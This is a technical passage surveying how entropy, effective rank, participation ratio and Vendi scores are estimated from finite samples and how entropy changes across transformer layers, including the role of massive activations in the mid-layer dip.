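|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.73 |
| 4 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 1.01 |

A Gaussian-kernel score means little unless the paper also gives the bandwidth and the typical distance between vectors. When the bandwidth is much smaller than that distance, each vector is similar only to itself and the score depends only on the number of samples, and when it is much larger, all the vectors look alike.

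Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory*, set the bandwidth with a version of Silverman's rule of thumb:

σ = h · n^(−1/(4 + d))

Here n is the number of samples, d the number of dimensions and h a constant that the experimenter chooses. In high dimensions, the bandwidth is practically equal to h. For a batch of 128 images with 784 pixels each, the rule multiplies h by 0.994. Yu and colleagues chose h = 5 for the signals that pass forward through their image classifiers and h = 0.1 for the error signals that pass back during training.

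In theory, neither kind of signal can gain information about its source as it moves from layer to layer. Most of the estimates agreed with this, but some of those for the error signals did not. Yu and colleagues suspect that the errors became so small late in training that the rule no longer gave a suitable bandwidth. Shrinking all the vectors at a fixed σ has the same effect as raising σ, which moves the score towards 1 in the table.

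### The decay exponent

Another way to summarise a spectrum is to measure how fast it decays. In many networks, the i-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/i^γ. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) reports this pattern in the intermediate layers of three families of vision networks, and Li and colleagues found it in language models. The exponent γ is called α-ReQ, where α is unrelated to the order of an entropy. When γ is small, many directions carry similar variance, and when it is large, a few directions carry most of the variance.

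To estimate γ, one plots the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its position, fits a straight line and reverses the sign of its slope. Arputharaj and colleagues warn that the result depends on which part of the spectrum the line is fitted to. For example, with eigenvalues 16, 4 and 1, the first two give an exponent of 2 and the last two give 3.4.

Arputharaj and colleagues fit the line from the tenth eigenvalue to 90% of the way down the spectrum. In a spectrum of 1,000 directions with an exponent of 1, this leaves out the top nine directions, which hold 38% of the variance. Making the largest eigenvalue 100 times larger would not change the fitted exponent, but would reduce the stable rank from 7.5 to 1.06.

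Li and colleagues note that the exponent, unlike RankMe, does not change with the number of dimensions. With γ fixed at 1, the exponential of the spectral entropy rises from about 180 with 1,000 dimensions to 740 with 10,000. The exponent is therefore convenient for comparing models of different widths, provided that their spectra follow a power law.

An exponent of 1 is also a mathematical boundary. Above it, the sum of the eigenvalues stays finite as dimensions are added, so the first few directions keep a fixed share of the variance. At γ = 2, for example, the order-1 effective number never exceeds 5.2. At or below 1, the share of any fixed number of directions shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added. Some researchers argue that exponents near 1 are associated with good performance. The section on training discusses this claim.

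### What changes the result and what does not

The kernel and the preparation of the vectors determine which changes to the hidden states affect the spectrum.

| Change to the hidden states | Covariance, centred | Cosine, not centred | Gaussian, fixed σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all of them together | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply all of them by one number | No effect | No effect | Changes |
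| Add the same vector to all of them | No effect | Changes | No effect |
| Lengthen just one of them | Changes | No effect | Changes |
| Stretch all of them along one direction | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Rotation has no effect because it preserves all lengths and angles. This suits transformers, whose residual stream has no privileged basis.

Multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix by 100, and dividing the eigenvalues by their sum, the trace, cancels this. *Layer by Layer* claims that dataset entropy grows faster when every prompt has nearly the maximum prompt entropy than when every prompt has nearly the minimum, but its proof computes the order-2 entropy without this division. In the proof, the average vectors of the prompts point in random directions in both cases and differ only in length, so the difference in entropy comes only from length.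 With the division, which is part of the paper's definition, the two cases would have the same dataset entropy.

Stretching one direction, however, changes the shares. If the second coordinate of the four hidden states becomes ten times larger, the effective number falls from 1.65 to 1.04. No information is lost, because a later layer that multiplies the vectors by a weight matrix could divide that coordinate by ten and produce the same output as before.

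The reverse is also possible. Whitening rescales the hidden states along each eigenvector so that the variance is the same in every direction. This raises the effective number of the four hidden states to 2, the maximum for two dimensions, but anything a later layer can compute from the whitened vectors, it could also compute from the originals.

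## Estimating these measures from finite samples

An experimenter can compute the entropy of a next-token distribution exactly, but can only estimate the entropy of whole answers and hidden states from samples. The result therefore also depends on the number of samples. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed frequencies or the observed matrix as the true ones.

### Why plug-in entropy is too low

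A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Two tosses have a 50% chance of matching, which gives a plug-in entropy of 0, and a 50% chance of differing, which gives 1 bit. The plug-in estimate therefore averages 0.5 bits.

Plug-in entropy is too low on average for any source with more than one possible outcome. Observed frequencies vary from sample to sample, but their average over many samples equals the true probabilities. The entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "dog". Samples therefore have less entropy, on average, than their source.

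N samples contain at most N different outcomes, so plug-in entropy cannot exceed log N, which is 4.32 bits for 20 samples. With 20 samples, the estimate averages 4.30 bits for 1,000 equally likely answers and 4.32 bits for a million, while the true entropies are 9.97 and 19.93 bits.

### The Miller–Madow correction

When every outcome has appeared many times, the shortfall has a simple formula. If an outcome has probability p and observed frequency p̂, the curvature of −p log p lowers its contribution by about (p̂ − p)²/(2p). The average squared error of a frequency is p(1 − p)/N, so the outcome loses about (1 − p)/(2N) nats. Adding this up over m possible outcomes gives

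average shortfall ≈ (m − 1) / (2N) nats

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) attributes this result to Miller, Basharin and Harris. The Miller–Madow correction adds the shortfall back to the plug-in estimate. For 100 draws from the four-token distribution, it adds 0.02 bits to a total of about 1.75. For the ten answers about the date of a treaty, which gave three different years, it raises the semantic entropy from 1.30 to 1.44 bits.

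The correction fails when many outcomes are rare. For example, the earlier model gives a standard reply 96% of the time and otherwise one of 40,000 alternatives, each with probability one in a million. A typical sample of 100 replies contains the standard reply 96 times and four different alternatives once each.

| Estimate from 100 replies | Bits | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.85 | 1.81 |
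| Plug-in | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| Miller–Madow, m = 5 observed replies | 0.35 | 1.28 |
| Miller–Madow, m = 40,001 possible replies | 289 | about 10⁸⁷ |

Using the true m makes the correction far too large. It adds 0.005 nats for each alternative, but each contributes only 0.000014 nats to the true entropy and so can't account for a larger shortfall than that. The formula assumes that every outcome has appeared several times, but nearly all of the alternatives have not appeared at all.

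Usually m is unknown, and programs substitute the number of distinct outcomes in the sample. This number is at most N, so the correction is always less than half a nat, or 0.72 bits. With twenty samples, the corrected entropy estimate is therefore at most 5.0 bits, whatever the source's true entropy.

### The probability of unseen outcomes

The Good–Turing estimate uses a sample to estimate the total probability of all the outcomes that have not appeared in it. It is the number of outcomes seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. In the sample of 100 replies, four alternatives appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 4%, compared with a true value of 3.9996%.

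This works because the draws are interchangeable. In a sample of N + 1 replies, the chance that the last one differs from all the others equals the expected total probability of all replies not among the first N. Each draw has the same chance of being the only one of its kind, so that chance is also the expected number of replies seen exactly once, divided by N + 1. Good–Turing uses N draws instead of N + 1, which makes almost no difference in a large sample.

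Small samples give noisy estimates. Among the ten treaty dates, only 1852 appears once, so the estimated probability of an unseen date is 10%, but another ten answers could easily contain no dates that appear once, or three. If 20 sampled answers are all different, the estimate is 100%, and the sample sets no upper limit on the entropy.

The estimate covers only the combined probability of unseen outcomes, not their number, so the entropy can still vary widely. By Shannon's rule for two-stage choices, if 4% of the probability is unseen, the entropy is about 0.24 bits for whether a reply is among those already seen, plus 0.04 times the entropy within the unseen group. The second term is 0.61 bits if 40,000 replies share that 4% equally and 12.5 bits if all 10^94 possible 20-token answers do, yet a sample of a hundred replies would look the same in both cases.

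The estimate also does not give the probability of one particular unseen reply, which requires the methods in the section on rare behaviours. A model trained only on these 100 replies would have no examples of the missing 4%. The section on the loss of rare outputs describes what happens when such training is repeated.

### Counting matching pairs

Order 2 is easier because the collision probability is the chance that two draws match, and a sample contains many pairs of draws. Srivastava gives the standard estimate:

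Ĉ = Σ_v f_v (f_v − 1) / (N (N − 1))

where f_v is the number of times outcome v appears. This is the share of pairs of different draws that match. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the treaty dates, with counts of 6, 3 and 1, have 15 + 3 + 0 = 18 matching pairs, so the estimate is 0.40. The plug-in value is 0.46, because squaring the frequencies also pairs every answer with itself, which is always a match.

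If the draws are independent, the pair count is correct on average for any sample size and distribution. Yule's K, a measure of how concentrated an author's vocabulary is, equals this estimate multiplied by 10,000 (N − 1)/N. The words of a text are not independent draws, however, because a word that has just appeared is more likely to appear again.

Taking the logarithm brings back some bias. Because −log x is convex, underestimating the collision probability raises the estimated order-2 entropy more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The estimate is therefore too high on average, and it is infinite if no pair of samples matches, which happens 83% of the time with 20 samples from 1,000 equally likely answers.

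About 450 samples from those 1,000 answers give around 100 matching pairs. The standard error of the estimated collision probability is then about 10%, or 0.14 bits of entropy, and taking the logarithm adds a bias of less than 0.01 bits. With the same 450 samples, the plug-in estimate of Shannon entropy averages 8.40 bits. The Miller–Madow correction, using the number of distinct answers observed, raises this to 8.98 bits, still about one bit below the true value of 9.97.

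Srivastava notes that higher whole-number orders have similar estimates. At order 3, the estimate comes from counting the triples of draws that all match. Fractional orders have no equivalent, because a group of matching draws must contain a whole number of draws.

### Sample sizes by order

How many samples an estimate needs depends on the number of possible outcomes, k. *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions* (Acharya, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2014) shows how the requirement grows with k for each order, and gives matching upper and lower limits for whole-number orders above 1. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation* (Wang, 2026) settles the requirement for fractional orders. These results are for the least favourable distribution and a fixed accuracy. The last column of the table shows roughly how many times more samples are needed when k rises from 1,000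 to 100,000.

| Order | Growth of the sample size | Increase for 100 times as many outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | k² / log k | 6,000 |
| 1 | k / log k | 60 |
| 1.5 | k / log k | 60 |
| 2 | √k | 10 |
| 3 | k^(2/3) | 22 |

The row for Shannon entropy comes from *The Broad Optimality of Profile Maximum Likelihood* (2019). That paper's formula for fractional orders has a minimum in the exponent where Wang's has a maximum. The minimum appears to be a misprint, since it would make entropy of order ½ no harder to estimate than Shannon entropy in terms of k.

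Estimating Rényi entropy takes more samples at order 3 than at order 2. With k equally likely outcomes, the chance that α draws all coincide is k^(1−α), where α is the order, and N draws form roughly N^α groups of α. To expect at least one match, N must be around k^(1−1/α), which is √k at order 2 and approaches k as the order rises. *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) states that the constant in the proof by Acharya and colleagues grows with the square of the order, so their result for a fixed order does not apply to orders that increase with k.

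Entropy of order ½ is hard to estimate because outcomes with a tiny total probability can change it greatly. Suppose a model gives a standard reply except one time in 50,000, when it chooses equally among some number of alternatives. With 50,000 alternatives, the effective number of order ½ is 4.0, and with 25,000 it is 2.9. Telling these cases apart requires seeing many of the alternatives, and each one takes 50,000 draws from the model on average. The effective number of order 2 is 1.00 in both cases, so estimating it doesn't require telling them apart.

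For fractional orders, the best estimators replace p^α with a polynomial in p, whose whole-number powers can each be estimated from matching pairs, triples and larger groups in the sample. The proof that no method can do much better uses pairs of distributions that agree on these matching probabilities up to a high power but differ in the sum of p^α. A sample too small to contain larger matches looks almost the same under both distributions, so no estimator can reliably tell them apart. The same idea explains why estimating Shannon entropy takes nearly as many samples as there are outcomes.

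More accuracy also costs more samples. At order 2, halving the error takes about four times as many.

### Correcting the participation ratio

Estimates from hidden states have the same problem of pairing a sample with itself. If all the vectors have the same length and the mean is not subtracted, the participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. With P vectors, these self-pairs make up 1/P of the total and each has a similarity of 1, so they raise the average by about 1/P and lower the participation ratio.

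Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, extend this to a matrix with P inputs and Q neurons, each a sample from a much larger set. If γ is the true participation ratio, the plug-in value is on average given by

1/γ_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

The rule assumes that P, Q and γ are large, that the data are centred, and that all the rows have similar lengths, as do all the columns. If the true participation ratio is 100 and Q is 4,096, the rule predicts an estimate of 1/(1/483 + 1/4,096 + 1/100) ≈ 81 from 483 inputs and about 32 from 48 inputs.

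The plug-in estimate also shrinks the differences between layers. If one layer has a true value of 50 and another 100, the estimates from 48 inputs are 24 and 32, so a twofold difference looks like an increase of a third. Estimates from prompts of different lengths are not comparable either. At a true value of 100, a 20-token prompt would give about 17 and a 200-token prompt about 66, though these figures are rough because the tokens in a prompt are not independent samples.

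The correction averages only over different inputs and different neurons. In the simplest case, with the mean left in and every neuron observed, it is

γ̂ = Σ_{i≠j} k_ii k_jj / Σ_{i≠j} k_ij²

where k_ij is the dot product of hidden states i and j. For the hidden states (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), every k_ii is 10, so the numerator is 12 × 100 = 1,200. The squared dot products of the different pairs add up to 688. If these four vectors are a sample from a larger set, the estimate is 1.74 instead of 1.47.

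Centring complicates the formula because subtracting the sample mean, which depends on every input, mixes the inputs together. The centred version uses averages over two, three or four different inputs and therefore needs at least four. A program can compute the full sums and subtract the terms in which inputs coincide, rather than loop over all these combinations, and its running time then grows at the same rate as for the plug-in estimate.

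The numerator and denominator are each unbiased, whatever the lengths of the vectors. Their ratio still has a small bias, as does the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of the collision probability.

Chun and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50 and a little noise. They varied the number of inputs with neurons fixed at 100, and the number of neurons with inputs fixed at 200. At 200 inputs and 100 neurons, their rule predicts a plug-in value of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges, with a slight bias only at very few inputs or neurons.

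They then ran Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages and took the hidden state of each sentence's last token. All of a language model's neurons are available, so only the inputs are a sample. As expected, correcting for neurons alone did no better than the plug-in estimate, while correcting for inputs alone worked as well as the full method. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the plug-in values were far too low but kept the overall shape of the curve across layers. The corrected curve showed smaller features that the plug-in curve had flattened.

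The true dimensionality of Llama 3's hidden states is unknown, so this test shows only that the corrected estimate changes little with sample size. The estimate was also stable on recordings from mouse, macaque and human brains. The evidence that it settles on the right value comes from the artificial data.

### Bias in effective rank

The exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues has no equally simple correction. Random errors in the sample covariance matrix tend to push its eigenvalues apart. In a large sample of Gaussian vectors, an eigenvalue λ_i shifts on average by the sum of λ_i λ_j / (λ_i − λ_j) over the other eigenvalues λ_j, divided by the number of vectors. If the true eigenvalues are 8 and 2, a sample of 100 vectors gives 8.03 and 1.97 on average. The sample spectrum is therefore usually more uneven than the true one, which makes the entropy estimate too low.

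Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, analyses this bias in a study of how many labelled images a classifier needs. With K samples, the average error in effective rank is proportional to 1/K, with a constant that depends on the whole spectrum. Two layers with the same true effective rank can therefore have different errors at the same sample size.

The paper's general conclusion is sound, but its explicit formula omits terms from the derivation that are zero for a flat spectrum but generally nonzero for others. Gupta also claims that no invertible linear transformation changes the effective rank. This is false, because stretching one coordinate of the four hidden states changed theirs.

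Physicists already had an exact answer for a flat spectrum, in which m directions have equal variance. In 1993, Page, in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, calculated how much entropy one part of a randomly chosen quantum state has on average. *Exact analytical relation between the entropies and the dominant eigenvalue* (2022) describes the connection to sample covariance. The part's eigenvalues are those of a random matrix multiplied by its own conjugate transpose and divided by the trace, which is also how one gets the spectrum of a set of random vectors. With n samples and m no larger than n, Page's formula is

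average entropy = Σ_{k=n+1}^{mn} 1/k − (m − 1)/(2n) ≈ ln m − m/(2n)

Page showed that the approximation holds for large m and conjectured the exact formula, which others later proved. If there are fewer samples than directions, m and n switch places.

The table compares the approximation with the uncorrected participation ratio for 100 equal directions, leaving out the 1/Q term. The true value is 100 for both.

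| Samples | Exponential of Shannon entropy | Uncorrected participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 37.8 | 32.4 |
| 100 | 60.7 | 50.0 |
| 483 | 90.2 | 82.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.1 | 90.9 |
| 10,000 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

The uncorrected participation ratio is the worse of the two in every row. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2023) find in *Average Rényi Entropy of a Subsystem in Random Pure State* that for large n the order-α entropy falls short by about α(m − 1/m)/(2n), so the shortfall at order 2 is twice that at order 1. Plug-in entropies of equally likely answers behave the same way.

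The participation ratio, which is based on order-2 entropy, needs fewer samples than Shannon entropy only after correction for finite-sample bias. With 48 random vectors that have equal variance in 100 directions, there are 1,128 pairs of different vectors, and the corrected participation ratio has a standard error of about 4%. An uncorrected Shannon estimate would need more than 1,000 vectors to reach a similar error.

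Page's formula assumes complex numbers, but hidden states are real. Gupta suggests that the bias for real data might be about twice as large but does not verify this. *Quantum chaos, random matrix theory, and statistical mechanics in two dimensions* argues that the average entropy is the same, because the eigenvalues have the same average density. A calculation for a flat spectrum and many samples supports the second view. The shortfall is (m − 1)(m + 2)/(2mn) for real data and (m − 1)(m + 1)/(2mn) for complex data, which differ by 1% at m = 100.

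RankMe uses singular values, which gives small eigenvalues even more weight, so its value can keep rising for longer as the sample grows. Gupta leaves a bias-corrected effective rank to future work. Tools already exist for participation ratios, and Chun and colleagues note that the same method can estimate the sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues needed for higher whole-number orders.

### Convergence of the Vendi score

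When they introduced the Vendi score, Friedman and Dieng cited a proof that estimates of its underlying entropy converge at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. This rate alone does not determine how many samples are enough, because the error also depends on a constant that can be very large.

Ospanov and Farnia tested convergence on ImageNet photographs, represented as 768-dimensional vectors from an image network. With the cosine kernel, the order-1 Vendi score had almost settled by 5,000 images. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 30, it was still rising steeply at 20,000, and they could not go further because finding the eigenvalues took too much computation. The order-2 version, RKE, had nearly settled by 10,000 images with both kernels. They saw the same contrast between kernels in photographs of faces, in videos and in paragraphs GPT-4 had written about different countries.

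The two kernels behave differently because they can have different numbers of positive eigenvalues. The cosine kernel has at most 768 because the vectors have 768 dimensions. A Gaussian kernel can have infinitely many, most of them small. More of these small eigenvalues appear as samples are added, and order 1 gives them enough weight to raise the score.

For order 2, Ospanov and Farnia prove a guarantee that holds for every kernel in which each item has a similarity of 1 to itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for n at least 2 + 8 log(1/δ),

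| RKE_n^(−½) − RKE^(−½) | ≤ √(32 log(2/δ) / n)

where RKE_n is the score from n samples and RKE is its limit. Similar limits apply to all higher orders.

The guarantee allows much larger errors than the experiments show. With 20,000 samples and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.077. An observed score of 10 is then compatible with true values from 6.5 to 17, and an observed score of 100 with true values from 32 to about 1,900.

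Their guarantee for order 1, which holds only in finite dimensions, is looser still. At 768 dimensions and 20,000 samples, it allows an error of 12.5 nats, almost twice the largest possible entropy of 6.6 nats. The evidence that the cosine version converges at ordinary sample sizes therefore comes from the experiments.

RKE has the same self-pair bias as the plug-in collision probability. If the true score is 1,000, the average squared similarity over 2,000 samples is about 1/2,000 + 1/1,000, which corresponds to a score of 667. With 20,000 samples, the score is 952. Excluding the pairs that match an item with itself removes this bias from the average squared similarity.

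To make the order-1 score converge with a Gaussian kernel, Ospanov and Farnia propose a truncated Vendi score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the remaining share equally among them. For example, if the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04 and t = 2, the top two sum to 0.8. Adding half of the remaining 0.2 to each gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the score falls from 3.44 to 1.96.

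They prove that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to t. In their experiments, the score with t = 10,000 settled shortly after 10,000 samples. They also used a setting in each of two image generators to control the variety of its pictures, and the score rose and fell with that variety.

The truncated and original scores converge to different quantities. The truncated score cannot exceed t, and it does not depend on how the variance outside the top t directions is spread. Two common shortcuts for large samples, the Nyström method and random Fourier features, also approximate the truncated score rather than the original when used with a Gaussian kernel.

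### What a low-variance estimate can miss

In all these cases, the order-2 measure is easy to estimate because it gives almost no weight to the tail, while measures that depend on the tail need many more samples.

The same insensitivity can make order 2 the wrong choice. The model that spreads 4% of its replies over 40,000 alternatives and one that puts the whole 4% on a single alternative have effective numbers of 1.81 and 1.18 at order 1, but 1.085 and 1.083 at order 2. Reducing the standard error of the collision probability to just the size of the difference between the models would take about 50,000 replies. Yet the Good–Turing estimate can separate them with 100. In a sample of that size, the first model typically gives four different alternatives once each, which makes the estimate 4%, while the second typically gives the same alternative four times, which makes it 0.

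Comparisons require equal sample sizes. Srivastava found that a retrained GPT-2 used 24% fewer different words than the original when both texts had 13,000 words, but 43% fewer over the longest length that the two sets of texts shared. He recommends reporting the entropy profile at a stated text length, together with a separate measure of quality. A paper that reports any of these measures should state:

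- the order and the estimator, including any correction;
- the number of independent samples, and whether each one is a token, a prompt or a whole answer;
- for sampled outputs, how many outcomes appeared once and the resulting Good–Turing estimate;
- for hidden states, the numbers of inputs and dimensions, and whether the estimate includes pairs of an input with itself;
- for a Vendi score, the kernel, its bandwidth and any truncation;
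- the result at several smaller sample sizes, such as a quarter and a half of the data.

If the estimate is still rising between half the data and all of it, the sample is too small. Levelling off is weaker evidence that the sample is large enough. In the brain recordings that Chun and colleagues analysed, the plug-in participation ratio levelled off as they added images, but at too low a value, because the number of neurons was still limited. Error bars from the usual bootstrap can also be inaccurate, because it draws from the same data with replacement and creates duplicates that the original sample did not contain. These duplicates lower plug-in entropy further and add false matches to the pair count.

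## How entropy changes from layer to layer

A transformer produces new hidden states at every layer, so entropy can be measured once per layer for a single text. In many language models, it drops steeply in the middle layers and recovers near the end. The drop could mean that the network discards information in those layers, or that one token's vector has become so long that it dominates the calculation.

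### The dip in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues measure two kinds of entropy at each layer. Prompt entropy covers the token vectors of one text, and dataset entropy covers the average vectors of many texts. Both use raw dot products, so one unusually long vector can dominate either measure.

Prompt entropy, measured on Wikipedia articles, changes differently across the layers of Pythia, BERT and Mamba. In Pythia, a family of open models that predict the next token, it falls sharply in the middle layers and then rises again. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip is deeper in the larger ones. In BERT, an older transformer that reads a text in both directions, prompt entropy stays high in every layer. In Mamba, which processes text through a running state instead of attention, it varies less across layers than in Pythia.

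Skean and colleagues also tested how useful each layer's hidden states are as summaries of a text. They used 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, in which a program uses texts' vectors to classify, cluster, rank or compare them. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

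Skean and colleagues interpret the dip in entropy as a sign that the middle layers keep what matters and drop noise. In Pythia 410M, layers with lower entropy tended to score higher. But that model has only 24 layers, and entropy and score both change gradually with depth, so they could correlate simply because both curves bend in the middle, even if they were unrelated. Middle layers evidently do not need low prompt entropy to be useful. In BERT and Mamba, they also score higher than the last layers, without a deep dip in entropy. Skean and colleagues also compared Llama 3 with two versions retrained to produce better text embeddings, and one had higher prompt entropy than the original while the other had lower.

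The dip seems to be associated with autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the pieces before it. Of five image models, only AIM, which predicts image patches in order, had an entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers. The other four became more accurate through the last layer. This is weak evidence, though, because only one of the models is autoregressive and the five also differ in other ways.

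### One very long vector

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the dip to the first token of the input, which in many models is a marker for the beginning of the text. The researchers ran six models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Within the first few layers, the length of the first token's vector typically grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and prompt entropy dropped at the same layer. In each model, that layer was the same for every input, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M.

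Such extreme values are known as massive activations. They occur alongside attention sinks, in which many attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token although it carries little meaning. Near the end of the network, the vectors of the other tokens grow, the ratio of lengths falls from over 1,000 to under 10, and entropy rises again. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is long from the start, and the same imbalance arises because the network shrinks the other vectors. It later lengthens them again.

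A short theorem shows why one long vector is enough to lower the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector z_0, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let θ_i be the angle between z_0 and another vector z_i, and let a be the average of cos² θ_i, weighted by squared length. The largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix then satisfies

λ_1 ≥ M + aR

The proof uses the fact that λ_1 is the largest sum of the vectors' squared projections onto any single direction. In the direction of z_0, the first vector contributes its whole squared length, M, and each other vector contributes its squared length times cos² θ_i. The other vectors' contributions total aR, so λ_1 is at least M + aR.

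All the eigenvalues together sum to M + R. If c is the ratio M/R, the largest eigenvalue's share of the total is therefore at least

p = (c + a) / (c + 1)

For a matrix of rank r, the entropy is highest when the largest share is no bigger than this and the other r − 1 eigenvalues divide the remainder equally. This gives an upper limit:

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

If c = 1,000, a = 0 and r = 100, then p = 0.9990 and the three terms are 0.0010, 0.0069 and 0.0046. The entropy is at most 0.0125 nats, which corresponds to an effective number of 1.013, although the matrix has 100 non-zero eigenvalues.

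The ratio c is the first vector's squared length divided by the sum of the others' squared lengths, so it differs from the ratio of lengths. The next table converts between the two for a prompt of 100 tokens in which the other 99 vectors are equally long and perpendicular to the first.

| Length of first vector, relative to each other vector | c | Largest share, at least | Entropy in nats, at most | Effective number, at most |
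|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.503 | 2.98 | 19.7 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.990 | 0.100 | 1.11 |
| 315 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0125 | 1.013 |
| 1,000 | 10,101 | 0.9999 | 0.0015 | 1.001 |

The limit also depends on the number of tokens. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a first vector 100 times as long as the others gives c = 10, and the limit rises from 0.10 to 0.93 nats. Entropy can therefore dip less on longer prompts in the same network.

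On 100 samples of ordinary text, the limit almost equalled the measured entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M. The term aR stayed small compared with M, so nearly all of the effect came from the length of the first vector and very little from the angles between vectors. The theorem covers a single long vector, but real models sometimes have several, and the spectrum can then have a few large eigenvalues instead of one.

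### Removing the long vector

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues correlated the change in the first vector's length from one layer to the next with the change in entropy. The correlation averaged −0.9 across the models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Llama 3 8B was an outlier because its first vector is very long in almost every layer, so the length hardly changes between layers. The theorem predicts a strong correlation, since the first vector's length enters the entropy calculation directly. Both series are also mostly flat, so one or two large jumps at the same layers can produce most of the correlation.

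Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues obtained firmer evidence by altering the network itself. In Llama 3 8B, the feedforward block of the first layer produces the long vector. They set that block's output to zero for the first token and changed nothing else.

| Llama 3 8B | Normal | Without the block's output |
|---|---|---|
| First vector's length relative to the others | 100 to 1,000 times | within 2 times |
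| Entropy in the dip | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Share of heads with an attention sink | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |

(The range in the first row reflects a discrepancy in the paper, which gives a factor of 100 in one place and 1,000 in another.)

Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build the long vector in more than one stage. Removing one stage made the dip shallower, and removing all of them eliminated it. Capping the largest values in Pythia's first vector also raised the entropy. The link to attention sinks is weaker, since the sinks persisted in some models after the dip had gone.

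How far the entropy recovered is less clear, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give their values in bits but also call the plotted measure normalised entropy. If the values are in bits, 0.5 corresponds to an effective number of 1.4 directions, so the tokens would lie almost along one line even without the long vector, perhaps because they share a large offset. If the values are fractions of the maximum for 100 tokens, 0.5 corresponds to 10 directions.

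### Does low entropy mean less information?

Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as an information bottleneck. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues partly agree. They propose that the early layers mix information between tokens, the middle layers compress it and mostly stop mixing, and the last layers refine it into a prediction. They think the network compresses information through massive activations. The alternative interpretation is that the dip reflects the length of one vector, in which case it doesn't show what has happened to the other vectors.

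A calculation supports the second reading. Suppose again that c = 1,000 and that the other 99 vectors are perpendicular to the first. If all 99 lie along one line, the entropy is 0.0079 nats. If they point in 99 different directions, it is 0.0125 nats. The effective number is 1.01 in both cases. Prompt entropy therefore barely distinguishes a layer in which the other tokens have merged from one in which they are as different as possible.

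Entropy rises again near the end of the network, which supports the same conclusion. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's hidden states, so any distinction between tokens in the last layer must already have existed in the middle layers, even though their entropy was lower.

Tests of what the middle layers contain are consistent with this. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer's hidden states to answer multiple-choice questions and judge the sentiment of sentences. Accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where entropy is lowest. The network could still be compressing usefully, by discarding irrelevant detail and keeping what the classifiers need, but the low entropy is not evidence of this.

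Recomputing the entropy without the first token, or after dividing every vector by its length, would help to separate the readings. If the dip remained, the other tokens would have become more alike. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report neither calculation. Their experiment on Llama 3 is not a substitute, because removing the long vector also removes the attention sinks and so changes what every later layer computes.

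Skean and colleagues measured entropy at several points within each layer. They found only mild compression in the signals that a layer computes before adding them to the residual stream, and a marked drop in entropy after the addition. One of the points with mild compression seems to be the normalisation step before attention, which gives all the token vectors similar lengths. We would expect mild compression there if differences in length cause most of the dip.

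Skean and colleagues' tests with altered prompts gave more mixed results. Replacing more and more of a text's tokens with copies of others in the text sharply lowered the middle-layer entropy of Pythia 410M, so the tokens after the first have some effect on the dip, at least in that model. Replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary raised the entropy mainly in the first few layers. Skean and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper layers filter out noise, but a very long first vector would also keep the entropy low there, regardless of the other tokens.

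### Measurements across sentences

A different matrix can give a curve of the opposite shape. In the Llama 3 experiment described in the section on finite samples, Chun and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence, and the participation ratio rose towards the middle layers and then fell. They cite Skean and colleagues as reporting similar behaviour, but prompt entropy in Pythia falls over the layers where this participation ratio rises.

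The results differ because the two matrices have different rows. Chun and colleagues' matrix contains no first tokens, so it has no massive row like the one in the theorem. They also subtract the mean, which removes any offset that all the sentences share. The choice of model does not explain the difference, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the dip in Llama 3 8B. The order of the entropy does not explain it either, because one dominant eigenvalue lowers the effective number at both order 1 and order 2.

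Part of the rise may come from using the last token. Many sentences end in a full stop, which starts with the same embedding every time. Its vectors differ between sentences only once attention brings in information from earlier words.

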